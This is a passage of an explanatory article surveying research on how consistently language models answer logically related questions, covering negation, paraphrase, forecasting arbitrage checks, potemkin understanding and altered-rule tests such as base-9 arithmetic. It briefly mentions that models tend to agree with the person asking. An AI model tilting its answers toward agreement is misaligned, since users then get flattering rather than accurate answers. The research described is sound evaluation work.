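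Superficial rewording had little effect on GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 98.7% on questions that the researchers had put into the passive voice or changed in a similar way. It scored 94.6% on questions with the answer reversed, 84.6% on double negations and 72.4% on contrapositives. The best model in the study, o4-mini, got 96.9% of the question families right. It is a reasoning model, meaning it was trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

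GPT-5.4-mini's drop from 98.9% on the starting questions to 60.3% on whole families, mentioned earlier, sounds as if its reasoning collapses under questioning. But a family gives it five chances to slip, and small error rates add up. Most families contain a starting question, a contrapositive, a double negation, a reversed question and a passive. If GPT-5.4-mini's errors on these were independent, the chance of getting all five right would be

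0.989 × 0.724 × 0.846 × 0.946 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57

Some families have a different rewording in place of the contrapositive or the passive, which raises the prediction to about 59%. Gu and Chen say their rate for each rewording counts an answer as correct only if the model also answered the starting question correctly, which would make the prediction 62%. That description cannot fit all their figures, because o4-mini scored higher on reversed questions (99.1%) than on the starting questions of the same 350 families (98.6%). Either way, the observed 60.3% is about what independent slips would produce.

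The same calculation for other models gives a different picture.

| Model | Starting questions right | Whole families right if errors were independent | Whole families right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 59% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 74% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 84% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 74% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 93% | 96.9% |

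Where the last column is well above the prediction, the errors are concentrated in the same families. GPT-5.4 is the clearest case. It scored 86.6% overall both with and without extra reasoning effort, but it failed different families. Without the extra effort, it failed half of the nested negation families and 8% of those about "all" and "some". With extra effort, it failed 6% of the nested negation families and 80% of the "all" and "some" families, mostly because it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions. Publishing only the overall score would hide both weaknesses, so it makes sense to report results separately for each relation and each kind of reasoning.

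Models handle negation much worse in open questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks and asked each model the original and negated versions separately. When its original answer was correct, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated that answer under negation about 40% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna 52% of the time. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%.

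The models were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. One would expect the opposite from someone who understands the question, since a person who is sure that Madrid is the capital should find it easy to avoid saying Madrid. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four smaller models. The word "not" weakened the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that promote a favored alternative of the same type, such as Paris for capital cities. Research suggests that people first recall the original answer and then use it to decide what to exclude. The models seem instead to suppress the original answer, and they repeat it when the suppression is too weak.

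This is some of the best evidence that a consistency failure can reveal something about how a model works. Such evidence would be hard to get from accuracy on the original questions, because the models had answered all of them correctly.

### Paraphrases and irrelevant context

A paraphrase study is reliable only if its paraphrases ask the same thing as the original questions. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write paraphrases and discarded any that shared too many words with the original. They then used the same model to check that each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second program to check that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People compared about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, asked the same thing.

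The researchers tested 13 models on four datasets, two of factual questions and two of mathematical problems. They compared each model's result on the original wording of a question with its most common result across the paraphrases, and found that up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong. The 23% comes from very small models, such as Qwen-3 0.6B on competition mathematics. For GPT-4.1, the strongest model on factual questions, the figure ranged from 3% on school mathematics to 14% on obscure facts.

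Even GPT-4.1 scores much lower when a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right in every wording. On TruthfulQA, the test about common misconceptions, it answered 76.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording, 85.7% in at least one wording, and 58.5% in every wording. Average accuracy doesn't show this variation because gains and losses cancel out. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on the same test both with the original wording and by majority vote across the wordings, although its result changed on 23% of the questions.

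A tester can put irrelevant text before a question instead of rewording it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) did this in *Is This Your Final Answer?* to avoid accidentally changing the question's meaning. In one example, a math problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace follows the sentence "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." The researchers collected 30 answers to each question with such sentences and 30 without, then measured how much the two sets differed. They treated a small difference as a sign that the answer is credible.

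To test this, they measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Averaged over 16 models, the result was 0.917 on simple arithmetic problems, compared with 0.841 for consistency under paraphrase and 0.532 for asking models how confident they were. On high school statistics, the result for the consistency score was only 0.597.

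Shared misconceptions may explain the weak result on statistics. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that the models got wrong in the same way whatever came before them. Steady answers are a good sign of understanding in subjects like arithmetic, where the typical mistake is a guess or a slip, but a poor one in subjects where people and models tend to learn the same false rule.

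### When nobody knows the right answer

In the tests described so far, the testers had an answer key. Sometimes there isn't one, because the question is about a future event, experts disagree, or the system being tested is better at the task than any person.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) describe a general method for such cases. The tester finds inputs related in a way that people can verify, works out what the relation implies about the correct outputs, and looks for system outputs that contradict this. They tried the method in three areas.

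One study tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No person can say what the right rating is for a difficult position, but even a beginner can see that some positions are equivalent and should get the same rating. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, for instance, turning the board by 90° changes nothing. Across 200,000 such positions, turning or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move and rated its side's chance of winning at 68%, but rated that chance at zero after the move was played.

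In forecasting, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events years away and checked whether the answers were consistent. For example, the predicted world record for the men's 100 metres should never get slower over time. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 committed strong violations in 11% of negation pairs and 16% of predictions over time. The figure rose to 59% on a harder check, in which they asked for the probability of each of two events and of each one given the other. The probability that both happen must be the same whichever event the calculation starts from.

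The third area was law. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. They then made each record better or worse and asked again. Hardly anyone thinks a suspect deserves bail more for having committed an extra crime, even though people may disagree about who deserves it. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

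Making a model more consistent on one check can make it less consistent on another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together, strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### A bet that the forecaster must lose

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how badly two forecasts disagree by how much money a bettor could be sure of making from them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it will not. The forecaster should then value a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry at 50 cents. A bettor who sells the forecaster both tickets at those prices collects $1.10 and pays out $1, making 10 cents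 whether or not it rains.

| | Ticket for rain | Ticket for no rain | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster pays | $0.60 | $0.50 | $1.10 |
| Forecaster receives if it rains | $1 | $0 | $1, a loss of 10 cents |
| Forecaster receives if it stays dry | $0 | $1 | $1, a loss of 10 cents |

The bettor doesn't need to know anything about the weather. Whenever the two probabilities add up to more than 1, the forecaster loses the excess. If they add up to less than 1, the bettor buys both tickets from the forecaster instead and keeps the difference.

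Paleka and colleagues use a more refined version in which the price moves as the bettor trades. For probabilities p for an event and q for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, V is about 0.01, which the researchers made the threshold for failing a check. The formula gives more weight to errors near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but V is about 0.057, nearly six times as large. This seems right, because the first forecast implies an 11% chance of the opposite outcome while the second gives it 1%, and those chances would lead to very different decisions about buying insurance, for example.

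Ten consistency checks applied to models from 2024 covered paraphrase, negation, entailment, combinations with "and" and "or", and conditional probabilities. In a conditional check, for instance, the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B if A happens must equal the chance of both. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half of the negation checks.

Recent models can still be inconsistent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with access to web search. Its probabilities for an event and for its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the totals were off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models. The difference may come from how the questions were asked. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compares probabilities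 for several outcomes of one event, such as the price of bitcoin passing different levels, and a model can easily keep these consistent when they appear together. The GPT-5.1 forecaster received each question on its own. A tester who wants to know whether a model has one view of a subject should therefore ask related questions in separate conversations.

### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

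If consistent forecasters were also accurate, a tester could use consistency to judge forecasts about 2028 before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues checked whether consistent forecasters were accurate on questions that had since been settled. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

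How closely consistency tracked accuracy depended heavily on the check. On questions from forecasting websites, violations of the conditional-probability rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so the less consistent forecasters were nearly always the less accurate ones. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions generated from news articles. With all ten checks combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, respectively. The sample of forecasters was small, and part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

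Checks on conditional probabilities are probably more informative because they are harder to pass by accident. A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, and one of the conditional probability checks. The same forecaster would fail the multiplication rule above, which requires an answer of 25% (0.5 × 0.5) where the forecaster would say 50%.

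Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate, even if consistency and accuracy are correlated across models. When Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the nearest consistent ones, consistency improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither consistency on other checks nor accuracy reliably improved.

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which making two forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because anyone who wins by 5% has also won by 1%. The obvious compromise is to change both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the compromise makes it wrong.

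In one experiment, moving GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, and asking a language model to reconcile them made it 4.0% worse, though the results were perfectly consistent. Training a model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them improved the score by 9.3% and removed most of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the same method improved it by only 2.7%. A contradiction is a good reason to look at the evidence again, but it doesn't show which forecast to change.

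### What a failure proves, and what a pass does not

If all of a model's answers are right, they are consistent. So if they are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake in all of them.

Consistent answers can be worthless, as the believer and the forecaster who always says 50% show. A model that answers "cannot be determined" to every question is also consistent, because if a claim is undetermined then so is its negation. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a way to make a model's answers to a statement and its negation consistent, partly by getting it to say "unknown" less often, but warns that a system can satisfy the logical relation and still be wrong about the task. Passing a consistency check does rule out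 every combination of answers that the check would have caught. How much is ruled out depends on how many different checks the model faced and how easily a guesser would have passed them.

A failed consistency check counts as proof against a model only if the questions are related in the way the tester intended. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but accept that a reader could take some of them to describe different events. This matters most when failures are rare. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1's result changed on 3% of the school mathematics problems, and people doubted between 2% and 8% of the paraphrases they checked, so some of those changes may come from faulty paraphrases rather than the model. The researchers repeated the validation with stricter judges, though, and reached the same conclusions.

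Answers to negative questions are especially easy to misread in English. One CRTBench question is "Is the ground not wet?", and the answer key gives "no", but a person who knows that the ground is wet might reply "Yes, it is." *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses wording such as "Is it false that…" in its main question forms because "Is it not correct that…" sounds like an invitation to agree, and models have a known tendency to agree with the person asking. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is strange enough that some models may treat the "not" as a typing error, although the internal evidence from Yoon and colleagues points to a real difficulty with negation in the smaller models.

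GPT-5.4's 119 "cannot be determined" answers could also have more than one explanation. Gu and Chen attribute them to excessive caution about valid steps from "all" to "some", but logicians disagree about whether some steps of this kind are valid. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" doesn't imply that some unicorn has a horn, because there may be no unicorns. If any of the 50 families depend on such a step, the model lost marks for interpreting the question more strictly than its writers did.

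Inconsistent answers don't always show what the model failed to understand. One CRTBench family adds three negations to "cats are mammals". A model that gets these wrong has trouble with negation, as many people would, but it may know everything it needs to about cats. To test knowledge of zoology, a tester should choose rewordings that a competent zoologist would find easy.

A few extra steps can separate these explanations. The tester can ask the identical question several times, since some models give different answers from one run to the next. When Fluri and colleagues did this, randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases. The tester can also give the family of questions to knowledgeable people and drop any question on which they disagree. A failure that persists when the wording is clear and recurs in other families that use the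 same relation probably reflects something the model cannot do.

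## Asking for a definition, then asking the model to use it

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines of a verse rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. But when it had to complete a verse whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They call such a failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

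### Why an exam works for people

People trust school exams even though they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues think this is reasonable because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can reveal the mistake.

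To make this precise, they start with the set of all pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that assigns 1 to each text it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, and the set of these is F_h. A *keystone set* S is then a minimal set of texts for which the following is true:

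If f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Only a person who understands the concept gets every question in the keystone set right. The table shows a simplified case in which people can misunderstand haiku in just two ways.

| | The definition "5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | Valid | Valid | Not valid |
| Person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | Not valid | Not valid | Valid |
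| Person who thinks any three-line poem is a haiku | Not valid | Valid | Valid |
| A language model | Valid | Valid | Valid |

The definition is a keystone set by itself because both people who misunderstand haiku reject it. The 5-7-5 poem is not a keystone set, because someone who accepts any three-line poem as a haiku also classifies it correctly. The model accepts the correct definition but also accepts the 5-8-5 poem as a haiku, so its answer about that poem is a potemkin.

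Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model if the model can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a model could have its own strange misunderstandings and the exam would still work as long as each of them led to a wrong answer on some keystone question. Problems arise when a model makes mistakes that the exam's writers had no reason to look for.

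This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that a definition is a keystone for real people. Students often memorize definitions. The crammer in the pendulum example could do it, and so could a student who has learned the sentence about haiku but can't count syllables. The haiku student might answer exactly as the model does in the table. If such students exist, the definition is not a keystone, and people make the model's mistake too.

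Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a real keystone set may need more than a definition, so they simulated larger sets that also required up to four correct answers about whether something was an example of the concept. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more such questions correctly. The share of concepts understood more than doubled, from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four extra questions, though the researchers call this a modest gain. Ten right answers in a row is also a demanding standard. A model that is right 91% of the time would meet it only about 40% of the time if its errors were independent.

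### The benchmark

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. Where the definition was correct, they tested whether the model could use the concept in three ways:

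- *Classification*: deciding whether something is an example of the concept. The examples included recent competition poems, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had checked for biases.
- *Generation*: writing an example that meets certain constraints. For a literary technique, the model might have to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
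- *Editing*: changing something so that it becomes an example of the concept or stops being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The *potemkin rate* is based on the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The main table in the published paper gives 0.44 for classification, but this seems to be an error, because the seven models' rates in that table average 0.55 and a more detailed table also gives 0.55.

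The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. Random guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 mean chance performance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27.5% of the questions wrong. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so the models failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks.

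The results also varied a lot by subject. This table gives the share of wrong answers without any doubling, averaged over the seven models.

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models did worst at generating examples in game theory, but those tasks required more than applying a definition. One task was to create a three-by-three table of payoffs, sometimes with no repeated numbers, that had a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse). Many people who can define Pareto optimality would need scratch paper and several attempts. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 editing results, so the overall editing rate is a poor measure of performance on poems or biases.

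Simpler questions are better evidence of a gap between defining a concept and using it. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. But when asked for a possible third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered incorrectly, though any length between 5 and 9 would have worked. Someone who understood the rule would rarely make that mistake. However, the researchers picked such examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often models fail on questions this easy.

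### Asking a model to judge its own examples

A model that misuses a concept may have a coherent but mistaken idea of it, like the believer in the pendulum example, or it may have no settled idea of it. To distinguish these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed the model each one and asked whether it was an example. A person who thinks that haiku follow a 5-8-5 pattern would write 5-8-5 poems, accept them as haiku, and pass the test. Someone with no settled idea of haiku might reject their own poem.

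The resulting *incoherence score* is also doubled, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement at chance level. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself on 32% of its own examples and non-examples. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.02 in the published paper and 0.03 in another version, or between 1% and 2% without the doubling. The average was 0.22, or 11%.

The researchers conclude that models misuse concepts partly because they hold conflicting ideas of what those concepts mean. This explanation fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which contradicted itself on only 5% of its own examples but got 27% of the classification questions wrong and failed 41% of the generation tasks. Gemini may have had consistent but false ideas of the concepts, or it may have written examples that were easier to judge than the researchers' examples. An expert could tell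 which by checking whether Gemini's own examples were correct.

### An automated version

The researchers also developed a version of the self-grading test that needs no experts and works on any subject with a benchmark:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark described earlier. The test continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five more questions about the same concept.
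3. It answers each of them, and also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error in it.
4. In a separate query, it grades each answer as correct or incorrect.

Each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The average rate was 0.62, but this figure is also doubled, so the models' grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe this rate as a lower bound. If a model rejects an answer that it meant to be correct, either the answer or the grade is wrong. But the test misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, so the true number of mistakes could be higher. In one of their examples of a rejected answer, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, then graded this as incorrect.

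This argument supports a lower bound of 31%, not 62%. The bound also covers mistakes of any kind, including some that have little to do with the concept. A model might fail to plant an error when told to, or overlook a subtle one. The grading instructions also require the reasoning to be completely correct, so a model could reject a right answer because of one careless step.

The next table gives the results of both self-grading tests without the doubling.

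| Model | Contradicted itself about its own examples | Graded its own answers unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 33% |

GPT-4o and Claude did worst with their own examples but were among the best at grading their own answers, and Gemini did the opposite. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.5. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, the same models should do well on both. The tests seem to measure different things, so neither gives a general score for how well a model understands concepts.

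### How people would do

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their questions to people. They argue from selected examples that someone who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes the models made. This is plausible for rhymes and triangles, but less so for deciding whether the writer of a Reddit post shows "naive cynicism", a bias toward assuming that other people have selfish motives. Three psychologists labeled each post for each bias, and the majority decided the correct answer, so an outvoted psychologist would have been marked wrong too.

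*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) shows how much experts can disagree about concepts. Drucker and Mahowald asked Claude Opus 4.5 to find counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts such as "game", "neighbor" and "friend". For instance, a professional poker player who hates every minute is a counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples. Depending on the pair, two judges agreed on only 57% to 78% of the cases both had judged. Haiku have a more precise definition than friendship or games, so people would probably agree more about them. But where a concept has unclear boundaries, an error rate of 27.5% could be within the range of ordinary human disagreement.

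Opus also judged the same 60 counterexamples and accepted 60% of them, whereas the human judges accepted 32% on average. In nearly every disagreement between Opus and a person, Opus had accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. A model this lenient with its own work will miss many of its mistakes, so a self-grading test can undercount them.

Opus still rejected 40% of its own counterexamples, but this doesn't necessarily mean its concepts were incoherent. After each counterexample, the model revised the definition and then had to find a counterexample to the new version. Opus accepted 69% of the first counterexamples, but only 17–30% of those from the sixth round onwards. By then there may have been few good counterexamples left, but the model was instructed to produce one anyway. A tester can avoid this by letting the model say that it can't find one.

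People have illusions of understanding too. Frank Keil and Leonid Rozenblit found that people rated their understanding of devices such as helicopters and bicycles lower after trying to explain how the devices worked. In a potemkin, the model explains the idea well but can't use it. Asking for an explanation is therefore a good way to expose an illusion of understanding in a person, but to expose one in a model, a tester should ask it to apply the idea to a new case.

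### The gap between generating and judging

Researchers had noticed before 2025 that models can reject their own answers. They often call this the *generator–validator gap*, because the model first generates an answer and then validates it. West and colleagues (2023) reported that models could produce impressive work and then fail questions about it. Li and colleagues (2023) measured how often models accepted their own answers and trained them to do so more consistently.

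Models usually learn to judge whether a fact is correct before they can state it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight small models on invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm that the drug was the cure before they could name it, much as people can recognize a name they couldn't recall. A model at this stage might give the wrong drug and then correctly reject it, because it has only partly learned the fact.

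The researchers then changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new drug, but when asked to confirm an answer, they tended to accept both the old drug and the new one. This inconsistency is more serious, and a tester who only asked for the cure would miss it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it happens because the new training texts never say that the old answer is wrong. Real-world texts can leave this out too. For example, an article about a new chief executive doesn't always say that the old one has left.

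A difference between what a model generates and how it judges answers isn't always an inconsistency. A model asked to name a mammal may answer "dog" far more often than "tapir", even though it would confirm that both are mammals. It has to choose one answer, and favoring one doesn't imply that the others are wrong. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) accounts for such preferences when training models to make generation and judgment agree. This raised the correlation between the two by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method, without making the models worse at judging.

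### What remains in newer models

The models in the 2025 benchmark are now old. Later studies found that newer models still sometimes contradict themselves or fail to use a rule they can state. Those studies used different concepts and prompts, so they can't show how much potemkin rates have fallen since the benchmark.

In the closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) gave 12 self-grading tests on 491 concepts, many from medicine and finance, to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. Without the correction for chance, they disagreed with themselves about 5.5% of the time on examples and 16.5% on non-examples.

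The average across the two tests is 11%, the same as in 2025. The new study asked about different concepts and told the models to avoid textbook examples, so the matching averages don't show that models have made no progress. GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, had the worst incoherence score in 2025 but came close to a perfect score on several of the new tests. The results evidently depend a great deal on the choice of concepts and the wording of the prompts.

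Newer models also differ widely from each other. GPT-5 was inconsistent on 2% of its examples and about 5% of its non-examples, compared with 18% and 72% for Mistral Large. Each figure comes from a small number of cases, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more consistent models tended to repeat more medical mistakes from a set confirmed by doctors, even after accounting for the models' scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept, so the result depends on differences between only ten models.

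It also depends heavily on one test, in which a model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to recognize that the reasoning is incomplete. On average, the models did no better than chance at this. But the example in the instructions is mistaken. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the instructions treat "11 is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3" as incomplete reasoning because it doesn't rule out divisibility by 5. It doesn't need to, because every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3. A model that wrote this sentence and then judged it sufficient would be right, but would lose marks for inconsistency.

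In this test, the consistent answer is always "yes, the reasoning is incomplete", so a model that tends to say yes would also get a high score. The researchers acknowledge they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to agree. Their finding is a good reason not to treat consistency as a sign of safety in medicine, but it doesn't show that consistency makes models more prone to mistakes.

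The gap between stating a rule and using it has also appeared in other subjects. *CORE* (2025) reports that when models were asked about the concept behind a mathematics exercise they had just failed, they could give a correct and complete definition most of the time. This shows that a correct definition doesn't guarantee a correct solution. It doesn't show how often models can define a concept but fail to use it, because the researchers only asked about exercises the models had failed.

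*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro problems set in worlds with altered physical laws. In a typical failure, the model correctly identified that a quantity decayed exponentially with time, which would have earned full marks on a test that asked only for the law. But it then used a formula from ordinary physics to calculate the answer, and its answers implied different decay rates for different kinds of problem.

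## Changing the facts to separate working out from recall

A physics problem set in a world with altered laws is a what-if question, so answering it requires knowing how the outcome depends on the law. A model also can't easily answer it from memory, because textbooks describe the actual world and are unlikely to contain the answer. Woodward's account of explanation and the worry about memorization therefore lead to the same kind of test, a memorization probe, which compares a model's results on familiar questions with its results on new or altered ones.

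### Four ways to alter a test

Suppose a model does well on the pendulum questions in a textbook chapter. A tester who suspects that it has memorized the answers can try four things:

- *Fresh questions.* Someone writes new pendulum questions that are as difficult as the textbook's.
- *New names and numbers.* The tester keeps the wording of a question but replaces the 1 m string with a 2.5 m one, or the Moon with Mars.
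- *A new rule.* The tester asks what would happen if gravity pulled every bob equally hard, whatever its mass.
- *A change and its reversal.* The tester asks for the period of a 1 m pendulum, lengthens the string to 4 m, then shortens it to 1 m again. The last answer should match the first.

The mass of a real pendulum's bob doesn't affect how long each swing takes, because a heavier bob is harder to move but gravity pulls it harder in the same proportion. Suppose instead that gravity pulled every bob with the same force. A 4 kg bob would still be four times as hard to move as a 1 kg bob, so each swing would take twice as long. Someone who knows why mass normally doesn't matter can work this out, but reciting "mass doesn't matter" from memory gives the wrong answer.

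A lower score on the altered questions can have an innocent cause, and the likely causes differ between the four procedures.

| Procedure | What a lower score suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | The model remembered some of the old answers | The new questions are harder |
| New names and numbers | The model relied on the original wording or values | The arithmetic is harder, or a variant no longer makes sense |
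| A new rule | The model's method only works under the usual rule | The task is harder, the format is unfamiliar, or the model misread the rule |
| A change and its reversal | The model lost track of what the change affected | The change or its reversal was badly worded |

Chance can also lower a score, because many models select at random among several likely answers. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that one can find out what such a model would have output for a different prompt by simply running it on that prompt. A single run gives only one of the possible answers, so the tester should repeat the run to see how often each answer comes up.

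### A new rule: arithmetic in base 9

People normally write numbers in base 10, where the columns stand for ones, tens and hundreds. In base 9 they stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones, and the digits run from 0 to 8. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, the right-hand column adds up to nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The left-hand column is then 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. We can check this by converting to base 10, where the sum becomes 25 + 56 = 81, or one eighty-one.

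The wrong answers also show what kind of mistake the model made. A model that answers 89 has ignored the rule (base 9 has no digit 9). One that answers 90 carried correctly in the first column but failed to carry in the second. One that answers 81 found the right total but reported it in base 10. The test also needs a sum whose answer differs between the two bases. The answer to 12 + 34 is 46 in both, so a model that ignores the rule would get it right.

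Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. To check that the models had understood the rule, they also asked a simpler control question: which number comes next? In base 9, the number after 18 is 20. If a model answers 19, it has not taken in the rule, and its mistakes on the sums say little about whether it could apply the rule. These are the results for GPT-4 when the researchers told it to think step by step:

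| Base | Sums right | Control questions right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 98% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 90% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 100% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 91% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 100% |

Misunderstanding the rule can explain only a small part of GPT-4's drop in accuracy in base 9. A two-digit sum needs at most two carries, so if GPT-4 had got 10% of carries wrong, it would still have got about 81% of the sums right.

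GPT-4's results follow how common each base is more closely than how hard it is. Answers in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than answers in base 10, which could make base 9 harder, but answers in base 8 are longer still, and GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9. The difference was even larger without the instruction to think step by step (82.3% against 23.4%). Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so a model has probably seen far more examples of them than of base 9.

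However, GPT-4 got 88.4% of base-9 additions right when the prompt included 16 solved examples. It could evidently learn the procedure from examples, but it could not reliably derive it from the rule alone, whereas someone who understood why people carry could. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people might also do worse in an unfamiliar base if they were in a hurry, though not if they had enough time.

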